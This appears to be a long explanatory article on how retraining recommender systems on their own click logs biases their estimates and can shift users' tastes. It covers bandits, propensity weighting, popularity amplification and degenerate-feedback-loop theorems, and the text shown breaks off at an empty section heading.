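# Retraining feedback loops in recommender systems that optimize immediate clicks

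## Short-sighted recommenders and the data they create

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a collection too large to browse. It might choose the posts in a social feed, the songs on a music app's homepage, or the film at the top of a streaming menu. Most large platforms choose items by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) includes Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit among these platforms, and says the core of the ranking formula is usually a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance of a click. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the feed code that X (formerly Twitter) published in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement.

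A recommender is myopic if it is trained to optimize only the immediate response, such as the next click. Platforms repeatedly retrain these systems on logs of how users responded to earlier recommendations, so each new model learns from data that earlier models helped create. The worry is that this cycle distorts what the system learns about its users, or changes the users themselves.

A recommender trained only to predict immediate clicks can still change its users, even though its training objective includes nothing they do later and so training does not reward it for changing them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives a benign example, in which a listener finds a new favourite album through recommendations.

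### Short and long horizons

The simplest myopic recommender is a click predictor. Its input is a description of a user and an item, and its output is a probability *p* that the user will click. In training, engineers compare *p* with the log (*y* = 1 for a click, *y* = 0 for none) and adjust the model to lower a loss, typically

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. The system then shows whatever scores highest. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this recipe as common in the industry.

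A pure click predictor has a weakness. An article with a poor early record may never reach the screen again, even if that record rests on a dozen views. A contextual bandit deals with this. It is a learner that picks an item in light of what it knows about the user (the context), observes the reward of that item and no other, and balances trying uncertain items against exploiting the ones that already do well. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire tested one for the front page of Yahoo in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). Human editors kept up a pool of articles, refreshed every hour, and the algorithm, LinUCB, had to decide which one to highlight for each visitor. *Personalized Web Search* (2015) writes out its rule: choose the article *a* with the largest value of

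*x*ᵀ*θ*ₐ + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*ₐ⁻¹*x*).

The first term is the estimated click rate for a visitor with features *x*. The term under the root measures how uncertain that estimate is, where *A*ₐ summarizes the visitors who have already seen the article. The parameter *α* sets how much this uncertainty raises the article's score.

A bandit looks ahead in one respect, since it gives up some clicks now for information that will win clicks later. But its reward is still a click from one visitor at a time, and the standard theory assumes that the stream of visitors stays the same whatever the algorithm shows them. The algorithm gets no extra reward when a good article makes a visitor come back more often.

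Long-horizon reinforcement learning drops that restriction. It trains a system to maximize a discounted sum of rewards,

*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *γ* lies between 0 and 1. Setting *γ* to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, which is the myopic case. *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018), a survey, describes a news recommender of the long-horizon kind that counts how often users return as well as what they click. A system like this can profit from showing something today that makes the user click more next month. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that such training creates a direct incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. It is also hard to do. When someone starts visiting an app more often, as *PrefRec* (2022) points out, nobody can tell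 which recommendation brought that about. This difficulty helps to explain why short-horizon training remains so common.

### One turn of the retraining loop

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn's feed ranks posts and learns from members' reactions. When a member opens the feed, retrieval systems gather candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely the member is to dwell on it for longer than a set time, or to like, comment or share. A formula with fixed weights combines these predictions into one score. The system sorts the posts by score, and some business rules make final adjustments. Each post that appears on the member's screen becomes a training sample, together with the member's reaction or lack of one. For the older of the two ranking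 models in the paper, LinkedIn kept only a random tenth of the posts that drew no click. The next day, engineers update the model on the new samples, and the updated model ranks the posts members see next.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) formalizes the same cycle. A scoring function *R*(*u*, *i*, *t*) estimates how relevant item *i* is to user *u* at time *t*, and the recommender shows the *k* items with the highest scores. The user chooses from that list or, in some cases, independently of it. These choices train the next version of *R*. The independent choices matter because they are the only logged choices that the list did not directly shape.

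The speed of the loop varies between systems. Disney+ retrains its homepage ranker frequently during the week, according to *DRanker* (2026), and *LiRank* (2024) describes an earlier LinkedIn system in which engineers retrained a component for short-lived posts every eight hours. Platforms retrain often because models go stale. In *X-split Argus* (2026), a frozen model lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage over the production system for each day since its last training data, even though it kept receiving up-to-date user histories. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) found that a model six months out of date had lost 3.40 points of its gain. Neither measurement separates changes that would have happened anyway, such as new ads or a new season, from changes that the recommendations caused.

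*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this loop in a YouTube Music homepage ranker that trains continuously on the last four weeks of logged impressions (an impression is one showing of one item to one user). The paper describes how the loop normally sustains itself: items that the model ranks highly get impressions, some of those impressions lead to engagement, and that engagement gives the next training run new evidence in favour of the same items. For two weeks, the researchers multiplied the scores of newly released music by a bonus for a share of users, without changing the model. Impressions of new releases jumped in the first days but returned to normal within a few more days, and engagement with new releases showed no significant change.

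Their explanation is that the log filled up with new releases that users had seen and not clicked, so the next model scored those items lower and partly cancelled the bonus. Retraining was only part of the cause, because other parts of the homepage, which demote over-exposed items, reacted faster than the ranker did. The feedback loop damped a disturbance here, although no objective had been written to offset the bonus. The usual fear is that such a loop will amplify disturbances.

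### What the word "shift" can mean

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learner's data caused by its own predictions or actions. For example, a news feed causes ADS if it drops foreign reporting from its top slots and its log soon has hardly any responses to foreign reporting. An election that brings in many new readers also changes the data, but this is not ADS because the feed did not cause it.

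Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be either a covariate shift or a concept shift, a distinction statisticians had already made. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the system or which inputs arrive, *P*(*x*). Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in how a given user responds to a given item, *P*(*y*|*x*). Their example is a false story that readers find more believable after seeing it once, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories. Neither shift is bad by definition, since a collision alarm that works well also changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

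For recommenders this vocabulary is still too coarse, because people use "shift" for at least four things:

- **Changed exposure.** The feed shows a reader more politics and less sport. The reader may be exactly the same person as before.
- **A changed estimate.** The model now scores this reader as a politics enthusiast. It may be right or wrong about that.
- **A changed user.** The reader has come to like politics more, and would choose it in a setting where the feed has no say. If that lasts, it is a preference shift.
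- **A changed user base.** Sports fans have left and politics fans have joined, while no individual has changed at all.

It is hard to tell from a click log whether the user base, the users' interests or their exposure has changed. Suppose that half of 1,000 readers click on 60% of the political stories they see and the other half click on 20%. If everyone sees one such story, the click rate is 40%. If half of the less interested group then quits, the rate among the remaining 750 readers is 350/750, or about 47%. The rate also rises to about 47% if everyone stays but the less interested group becomes more interested in politics and clicks on 33% of such stories. It also rises to about 47% if the readers and their interests stay the same but the feed sends two thirds of its political stories to the more interested half. A log that identifies each reader would help, though a reader's click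 history would still depend on what the feed showed them.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer classification. It models an automated decision system as a chain of components and classifies feedback loops by which component the decision feeds back into. In a recommender, the decision is what to show.

| Loop | What the recommendation alters | Example in a news feed |
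|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is there to receive recommendations | Readers who get nothing they like leave |
| Individual | The person's actual interests or opinions | Articles move a reader's view on an issue |
| Feature | The measurements that describe the person to the model | Recorded reading time depends on what the feed offered |
| Model | The data that trains or tests the next model | Only articles that appeared produce a click or a non-click |
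| Outcome | The response itself, before the system records it | A recommended story draws extra clicks from readers whose interest in it is no greater |

Several of these loops can run at once. The feature loop operates even when the individual loop does not, so a reader's profile can change while their tastes stay the same. Pagan and colleagues also stress the difference between the individual and outcome loops. In both, the recommendation changes what a person consumes, but only in the individual loop does it change their interests. Both count simply as shifts in the data in the theory of performative prediction, which covers, among other things, when retraining stops changing a model.

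The unqualified term "feedback loop" often refers to only one row of this table. In their literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) use it to mean the model loop unless they say otherwise. A result about feedback loops in that sense may have no bearing on whether anyone's preferences changed.

### Side effects and incentives

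A system scored on the accuracy of its click predictions can raise its score by predicting better or by making users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues defined terms for discussing the second, unwelcome option. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise measured performance, and *absent* otherwise. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way.

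If some types of reader are easier to predict than others, a recommender could raise its accuracy over the coming months by driving the unpredictable ones away. It has an incentive to do so if performance is measured over that period, but not if performance means only the loss on a single click. A myopic training procedure hides the incentive because it scores each prediction separately and ignores how today's ranking affects who visits next month. The test set in machine learning is a familiar parallel. Any model could raise its test score by memorizing the answers, but engineers keep this incentive hidden by leaving the test data out of training.

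Many developers add an outer loop to training, in which they compare several trained models and keep the better ones. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, this was enough to reveal incentives that the inner loop, the training of a single model, had hidden. If a system does not drive readers away, that is only weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from it, because the system may have had too little data or capacity to work out how to drive them away.

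Suppose two feeds both leave their readers fonder of political news than they were a year ago. Engineers at the first train a click predictor, which ranks political stories highly because they get clicks today, and readers who see a lot of politics come to like it more. Managers at the second run twenty versions of the ranker for three months each and keep the one with the most clicks at the end, which wins because its readers have grown fonder of politics. The change in readers may be identical. It is a side effect in the first feed, since training would have produced the same ranker if readers' tastes had been fixed. The second feed's managers selected their ranker for the clicks that the change produced, whether or not they knew it.

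This difference affects which remedies could work. Shortening the period over which managers compare versions should weaken the effect at the second feed, but it would do nothing at the first, where there was no incentive to remove. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, "which may still occur incidentally". They add that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with neither incentive, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

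Each claim about a recommender therefore needs different evidence. Researchers can determine whether a feed changed what its users see from a record of what appeared on screen. To find out whether it changed what users want, they have to observe choices among options the feed did not pick, or ask users directly. Selection is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to show that the system would have turned out differently if changing its users had brought no gain.

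## How a model's own recommendations bias its training data

The retraining loop can lead a recommender to wrong answers even if users' tastes never change and the recommender only has to learn each user's fixed chance of clicking on each item. Further retraining can leave these errors in place or make them larger.

### What the log leaves out

A click log records responses only to items that earlier models showed, so it reflects those models' rankings as well as users' preferences. Users also bias the data, because they seldom watch and rate films they expect to dislike. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a response is recorded depends on what the response would be.

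This bias also misleads engineers when they test a model. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) built a dataset containing every user's rating of every film. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, as happens on real platforms, and used them to score two flawed predictors. The first predicted five stars for some films that users would have given one star, and the second predicted five for some that users would have given four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked much better. Its mistakes were on films with one-star ratings, which were rarely included in the test data.

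Position bias distorts even the responses that are logged, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. If 90% of users notice the first slot and 30% notice the fifth, an item clicked by half of those who notice it gets a 45% click rate in the first slot and 15% in the fifth. A model that ignores position will learn that the item is good or bad depending on where an earlier model put it. According to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), such biases reinforce one another through the feedback loop, as uneven data produce uneven recommendations, which make the next batch of data more uneven.

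### How an early mistake becomes permanent

Suppose a feed has two topics, and readers click on 50% of the stories they see about topic A and 60% of those about topic B. After the system has shown each topic ten times, B should have about six clicks, but there is a 17% chance that it has four or fewer. If B has four and A has five, a greedy system, which always shows the topic with the highest estimated click rate, will now show only A. Each retraining adds responses to A and none to B, so B's estimate stays at 40%. The system will return to B only if A's running average drops below 40%, and the chance that this never happens is about 65%.

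The opposite mistake, overestimating an option, corrects itself. If A had started with eight clicks and B with six, the system would also have shown only A at first, but A's average would then have fallen towards 0.5 and the system would have shown B again. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a system favours options with better records, the average logged result of each option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. In the paper's smallest example, a system shows two options once each and gives the third showing to the leader, or to the first option if they tie. With the click rates above, the expected estimate after three showings is 0.425 for A and 0.54 for B.

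This can happen even if B doesn't disappear completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) considers a learner that takes ten more samples after a good start but only one more after a bad start, so a bad start keeps far more weight in the final average than a good start does.

More initial data helps, but how much depends on how close the options are. After 100 showings, the chance that B's average is below A's true rate of 0.5 falls from 17% to under 2%. If B's true rate were 0.52, the chance would still be about 31%, though choosing the wrong topic would also lose fewer clicks. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that greedy learning can fail with substantial probability even when it starts with many samples.

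Real recommenders can use what they learn about one item to correct their estimate of another. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this is enough to keep a greedy system from getting stuck on an inferior option. The answer depends on whether there is a decoy, a possible but incorrect set of click rates in which an inferior option is best and has its true click rate. In the example, rates of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B are a decoy, which no amount of data about A can rule out. But if the system knew in advance that the two rates add up to 1.1, learning A's rate would reveal B's, and there would be no decoy. They proved that, when there are finitely many possible sets of click rates, a greedy system has a nonzero but possibly tiny chance of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists, and eventually learns to avoid inferior options if none does.

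Differences between users can also provide exploration. If the feed's estimates depend on who is reading, some readers will get B even while most get A. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning succeeds if click rates are a linear function of user features and the users are varied enough. Greedy learning fails in almost all cases if the only assumption is that similar users and items have similar click rates. Large platforms have very varied users, but their models are rarely linear, so these results don't establish how often lock-in happens in practice.

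### How popularity grows from round to round

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' interest in them justifies. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulates how this bias develops over repeated retraining. The simulation started from about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the MovieLens site, and compared three algorithms. One recommends what similar users liked, one learns hidden factors that describe users and films (Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR), and one recommends the most popular films that the user hasn't yet rated.

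In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm trained on 80% of the ratings and gave every user a ranked list of films. Simulated users picked from their lists with a probability that fell exponentially with rank. A formula then generated a rating for each pick from the user's usual ratings, the film's average rating and random noise, and the researchers added it to the data for the next round.

Over successive rounds, all three algorithms recommended more popular films on average, and their lists covered less of the catalogue. Both effects were strongest for BPR. The mix of genres in users' profiles also moved increasingly far from its starting point, more so for women, who made up 28% of users, than for men. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's representation of users' tastes changed, while the tastes themselves did not.

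They also give a formula for the growth. Suppose the data hold *D* ratings of films with an average popularity of *P*, and users accept *K* recommendations of films whose popularity exceeds that average by *θ*. The new average is

*P* + *Kθ*/(*D* + *K*).

With a million ratings, 10,000 accepted recommendations and a *θ* of 500 ratings, the average rises by about five ratings. The next model trains on this slightly more lopsided data, and the process repeats. But the formula assumes that *θ* is positive in every round, so it describes amplification but doesn't prove that it has to happen.

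The simulation is biased in the same direction because its users choose by rank alone. They accept a film they would hate as readily as one they would love, so the log never records a refusal. Real users do refuse recommendations, and in the YouTube Music experiment their refusals lowered the next model's scores. Mansoury's result is therefore better evidence that the loop can amplify popularity than of how fast it does so on a live platform. Stoecker and colleagues point out that amplification can also be beneficial, because it can bring a good item to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system kept showing it.

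### Exploration

The most direct way to correct a frozen estimate is to show the item again. The simplest scheme, *ε*-greedy, picks at random in a small fraction *ε* of cases and otherwise shows the option with the highest estimate. If *ε* is 0.1, topic B gets 5% of views while its estimate is lower than A's, or 100 showings in 2,000 views. About 60 of those showings bring clicks, which raises B's average from 0.4 to 64/110, or 0.58. This is well above A's rate, so the system switches to B. From then on, the random picks give A 5% of views, which loses about five clicks per thousand views.

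Other methods direct exploration towards the options whose click rates are most uncertain. Upper-confidence-bound methods, such as Yahoo's LinUCB, add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated click rate. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each option at random and shows the option with the highest draw. The logged averages are still biased, because these methods also collect less data on options that start badly. But in simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the estimate of the best option soon vanished under an upper-confidence-bound method, while under greedy selection it levelled off without disappearing.

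Slivkins and colleagues list several reasons why platforms are reluctant to explore. Exploration can show one user a poor item for the benefit of later users, and it takes more engineering than showing the best guess. A random item from a large catalogue is also usually much worse than the runner-up in a two-topic example. These drawbacks have led researchers to look for cases where exploration is unnecessary. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that a greedy system with enough options explores "for free". *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proposes a system that starts greedy and explores only if the data suggest that its estimates aren't converging.

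A platform can earn plenty of clicks this way and still make very inaccurate predictions about the items it has dropped. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in simulations of repeated retraining. When the recommenders started with little data, exploration made their predictions more accurate across all users and items, but whether it also raised users' ratings of recommended items depended on the algorithm and the simulated environment. A company that judges exploration only by the response to its recommendations may therefore see no reason to explore.

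### Weighting the log

If the system shows items with known probabilities, engineers can correct the log afterwards using inverse propensity weighting. This method divides each logged click by the probability that the system would show that item to that user. If a reader has a one-in-ten chance of being shown a story, the reader's click on it counts ten times, because the log would capture that click only a tenth of the time.

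Take again the 1,000 readers of whom half click on 60% of political stories and half on 20%, an average of 40%. The feed shows one political story, which each keen reader sees with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. About 450 keen readers and 50 others see it, and they click 270 and 10 times. The plain click rate is 280/500, or 56%. The weighted estimate is

(270/0.9 + 10/0.1)/1,000 = (300 + 100)/1,000 = 40%,

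which is correct.

The drawback is higher variance. If the less keen readers had only a 0.01 chance of seeing the story, about five of them would see it, and each of their clicks would count 100 times. One click among the five gives the correct estimate of 40%. With no clicks, which happens about a third of the time, the estimate drops to 30%, and with two clicks it rises to 50%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of readers often makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias. Schnabel and colleagues also note that overstating the smallest probabilities can help, since this limits the largest weights.

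A purely greedy system shows B with probability zero, so the log contains no new clicks on B to weight. Weighting can help only if the system first explores by sometimes showing B.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real ratings, measuring error on randomly picked items. In the first, Yahoo users had rated songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In the second, 290 online workers rated coats from a mock shop, and the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093. The corrected model had an advantage in the Yahoo test, where the gain was larger, because the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to help estimate the unknown probabilities, and the uncorrected model didn't use those ratings. In both tests, people had largely chosen for themselves what to rate, and the researchers trained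 each model only once. The results show that weighting can correct for selective data, but not what happens when a corrected model's recommendations shape the next log.

### Undoing the loop after the fact

Often the probabilities are lost and only the ratings remain. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) ask whether it is still possible to work out what users would have rated without a recommender. They treat the observed ratings as true ratings plus ratings that the recommender induced, and say that the two can't be separated without strong assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the recommender works from similarities between items, that a single constant *α* describes how often users follow its recommendations, and that its influence is too weak to overwhelm users' true tastes.

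Under these assumptions, the loop inflates strong patterns of shared taste, such as a liking for horror films, more than weak ones. If a pattern's true strength (its singular value in the ratings table) is *σ*, the loop turns it into *σ*/(1 − *ασ*²). With *α* = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 rises to 0.67 and one of strength 0.9 rises to 4.74, so the stronger pattern goes from about twice the strength of the weaker one to about seven times. Reversing the formula for each pattern recovers the true ratings, up to an overall scale.

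Sinha and colleagues turned this into a score for the share of ratings that a recommender has affected. Two collections of joke ratings from a site without a recommender scored 0.04 and 0.05, while Netflix scored 0.27 and the largest MovieLens collection scored 0.38. This ordering is sensible, but the score also reflects influences other than the recommender. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than fine food ratings, which surprised the researchers, who guessed that shared features such as a wine's age might be the reason. The method can flag a suspicious set of ratings, but nobody can check on real data whether it has recovered people's true opinions.

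A platform that keeps its old models can better correct for this bias. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes the retraining loop as a causal chain in which past ratings influence later recommendations only through the model's estimates. The platform knows these estimates, so it can compute how likely the system was to recommend each rated item at the time and weight the rating by one over that probability. This approximates the data the platform would have collected by recommending at random.

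Zero probabilities are a problem here too, because many services never recommend the same film to a user twice. The method of Krauth and colleagues fills these gaps with data from other times when the system could have recommended the film. In their main comparison, a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it cut the mean squared error by about 9%, from 2.001 without correction to 1.818. An earlier weighting method reached 1.896. The conditions were rather favourable, because each of a user's 100 top-ranked items was only ten times as likely to appear as any other item, so nearly half of the recommendations came from outside the top 100. A real feed that rarely recommends lower-ranked items would provide far less data for the correction. In their other simulations, a model that learned from random recommendations still did better in most cases than the corrected one.

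### How researchers test the corrections

Most tests of bias corrections leave out the feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of work on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model. This matters because simulations have shown that some corrections work at first but fail after many rounds of retraining. Stoecker and colleagues' own review started from 347 records and kept only the 24 studies that tested a correction in a live system or over repeated rounds of simulation. Of these, 14 used only simulation, seven used only live A/B tests, and three used both.

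The live tests mostly measured performance, such as click rates. An increase in clicks benefits the platform, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates of neglected items have become more accurate. Live comparisons can also mislead if both versions of a system learn from the same data. The best evidence that these corrections produce accurate estimates therefore comes from ratings of randomly chosen items, as in Schnabel's tests, and from simulations in which the researchers know the true values.

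### What a perfect correction would leave open

When Krauth and colleagues borrow data from other times, they assume that a user would respond to an item the same way at any time. They note that a model could instead let preferences vary over time. Even then, the correction would only stop past rankings from distorting the estimates. If months of political stories raised a reader's chance of clicking on them from 20% to 33%, a perfectly corrected model would accurately estimate the chance at 33%. Comparing this with an equally accurate estimate from before those months would reveal the increase, but not whether the recommendations had caused it.

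## How repeated recommendation can change what users like

Each recommendation might change the user's taste a little, so that the next model learns from clicks that reflect the changed taste. This is a separate problem from biased data, which can mislead a recommender even when tastes never change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of how recommendations change tastes. In its simulations, a myopic recommender with perfect predictions pushes the user's tastes to extremes.

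### One item, shown again and again

In the model, the user has an interest *μ* in each item. It is positive if the user is interested and negative if not, and it can take any value. An "item" can also be a whole category, such as political news. When the system shows an item, the user clicks with probability

*φ*(*μ*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*)),

which is 50% at an interest of 0, 62% at 0.5 and 88% at 2. The showing then changes the user's interest:

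*μ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ*ₜ + *δ* after a click, and *μ*ₜ − *δ* otherwise.

Interest in items the system doesn't show stays the same. The step *δ* is fixed for each item and can be positive or negative. A positive *δ* describes an acquired taste, where each click makes the user keener and each skip makes them less keen. When *δ* is negative, the user tires of the item after clicking and grows curious about it after skipping.

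The expected change from one showing is

*δφ*(*μ*) − *δ*(1 − *φ*(*μ*)) = *δ*(2*φ*(*μ*) − 1).

With an interest of 0.5 and a *δ* of 0.01, the average drift per showing is 0.01 × (2 × 0.6225 − 1), or about 0.0025. That is a quarter of a step, because most of the upward and downward moves cancel. But the drift gets faster as interest rises. If interest followed the average drift exactly, 500 showings would raise it from 0.5 to about 3.7, and the chance of a click from 62% to 98%.

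At an interest of zero, clicks and refusals are equally likely and the expected change is zero. If *δ* is positive, this balance is unstable. A user slightly above zero clicks more often than not, which raises their interest and makes the next click more likely, while a user slightly below zero drifts down in the same way. The further a user starts from zero, the less chance affects which side they end up on. With a *δ* of 0.01, a user who starts at 0.05 ends up on the positive side about 69% of the time, and one who starts at 0.2 does so about 98% of the time. If *δ* is negative, interest on either side of zero tends to move back towards it.

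### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure the distance ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ by squaring the change in interest for each item, adding up the squares and taking the root. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if, with probability one,

lim sup ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ = ∞,

so the distance exceeds every limit at some time but may shrink again afterwards. They are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability one,

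lim ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ = ∞,

so the distance eventually passes every limit and stays beyond it.

The two main theorems are about a single item that the system shows infinitely often. They allow any random rule for how interest changes, not just steps of *δ*. Let *F*(*μ*, *x*) be the probability that one showing changes an interest of *μ* by *x* or less, and let *f̄*(*μ*) be the average change.

**Theorem 1** gives conditions for weak degeneracy. *F* has to be continuous at (*μ*, 0) for every *μ*, and there has to be a threshold *μ*° such that

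*F*(*μ*, 0) < 1 for all *μ* ≥ *μ*°, and *F*(*μ*, 0) > 0 for all *μ* ≤ *μ*°.

Interest at or above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling. The proof relies on the fact that, from any point in a bounded range, a long enough run of moves in one direction takes interest out of the range. The chance of such a run never falls below some fixed positive number, so with unlimited attempts one is certain to happen.

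**Theorem 2** gives conditions for strong degeneracy. In addition to the conditions of Theorem 1, no single change may exceed some fixed size, and there has to be an *ε* > 0 such that

*f̄*(*μ*) > *ε* for all sufficiently large *μ*, and *f̄*(*μ*) < −*ε* for all sufficiently negative *μ*.

Interest goes to plus or minus infinity if, far from the centre, it moves outwards by at least a fixed amount on average. An item with a positive *δ* meets this condition because the average change in interest approaches *δ* when interest is very high and −*δ* when it is very low.

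The paper then mistakenly applies Theorem 2 to every item in its simulation. The simulation draws *δ* at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of the items have a negative *δ*. If *δ* is −0.01 and interest is 0.5, the expected change in interest is −0.0025. Interest in an item with a negative *δ* moves towards zero on average, however far from zero it is, which is the opposite of what Theorem 2 requires.

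Theorem 1 covers these items, because a click and a refusal are both always possible, but we learn very little about them from it. With a *δ* of −0.01, interest settles into fluctuations around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The theorem guarantees that a very unlikely streak will eventually carry interest to 1, and later to 10 and 100, but getting from 0 to 1 takes roughly 10²³ showings on average.

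The mistake affects individual items more than the paper's overall conclusion. The distance ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ covers all items together, so one item with a positive *δ* can make it grow without limit if the system keeps showing that item. The paper's appendix also describes a user whose interest converges to −*b*/*k*, which happens when each showing changes interest by *kμ* + *b*, with *k* between −2 and 0. Even when interest grows without limit, clicking changes little after interest reaches 5, because the chance of a click is already 99.3%.

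### Why an accurate model can speed up the drift

In the main simulation, Jiang and colleagues gave the user 100 items, with starting interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. The system showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders by how far the user's interests moved per step. The table lists them from fastest to slowest drift.

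| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest *δ* |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it reads off exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest randomly drawn click rates |
| Upper confidence bound | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus bonus |
| Random | Any five |

The oracle is a perfect myopic recommender that uses no information about *δ*. It causes so much drift partly because it concentrates its showings on a few items. Over 5,000 steps, the random recommender spreads 25,000 showings over 100 items, or about 250 each, while an oracle whose top five have settled shows each of them up to 5,000 times. These are also the items that interest the user most, so the user clicks them most reliably and downward steps are least likely to cancel the upward ones.

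The oracle's top five fill up with items that the user tends to like more as they are shown, even though the ranking never used *δ*. The user tends to lose interest in a top item with a negative *δ*, so it eventually drops out, while an item with a positive *δ* climbs further and stays. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five. Less accurate recommenders caused less drift because they sometimes showed other items while they learned.

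Only the optimal oracle picks items for their effect on the user. The oracle would rank items the same way if tastes were fixed, so the drift it causes is a side effect. Jiang and colleagues' claim that the optimal oracle maximizes clicks in the long run is doubtful, because a user who starts out disliking an item with a large positive *δ* will usually dislike it more after repeated showings. The paper's plots show interests moving in both directions under the optimal oracle.

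### Exploration and new items as brakes

Exploration can correct a frozen estimate, but it can also speed up drift. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's scores and ran it for 20,000 steps, a little noise made the drift faster. Without noise, the oracle can get stuck on five items that start with high interest but have a small *δ*. With noise, it occasionally recommends other items, and those with a larger *δ* can overtake the original five. As the noise increased further, the recommendations became more random and the drift slowed.

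Even purely random recommendation doesn't stop the drift if the pool of items is fixed, because every item still comes up infinitely often. A larger pool slowed the drift under the random recommender and the two bandits, since each item appeared less often. It sped up the drift under the two oracles, which had more fast-drifting items to find. With 10,000 items, the upper-confidence-bound method caused hardly any drift in 5,000 steps, because it shows every item once before repeating any, and 25,000 showings come to only 2.5 per item on average. Jiang and colleagues regard a large pool as only a temporary solution.

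A pool that keeps growing could do more to prevent drift. A system that shows five items per step can keep every item below a fixed number of showings if the pool grows at least in proportion to time, but not if it grows more slowly, because the average number of showings per item then rises without limit. The researchers tested pools of 100 + 5*t*^*η* items at step *t*, with *η* set to 0, 0.5 or 1, for 10,000 steps. Both oracles caused drift at every growth rate. Thompson sampling stopped causing it only when *η* was 1, while the random and upper-confidence-bound recommenders seemed to stop at 0.5.

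Under random recommendation, however, growth with an *η* of 0.5 only slows the drift. An original item would appear about 128 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 1,840 times in the first million, and the number rises without limit.

An *η* of 1 means adding five new items at every step, as many as the system shows. A news site may have plenty of new stories, but it can't keep adding new topics. The model also assumes that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in any other. If a reader's growing taste for politics carries over to each new political story, a steady supply of new stories won't limit that growth.

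### When interest spreads to similar items

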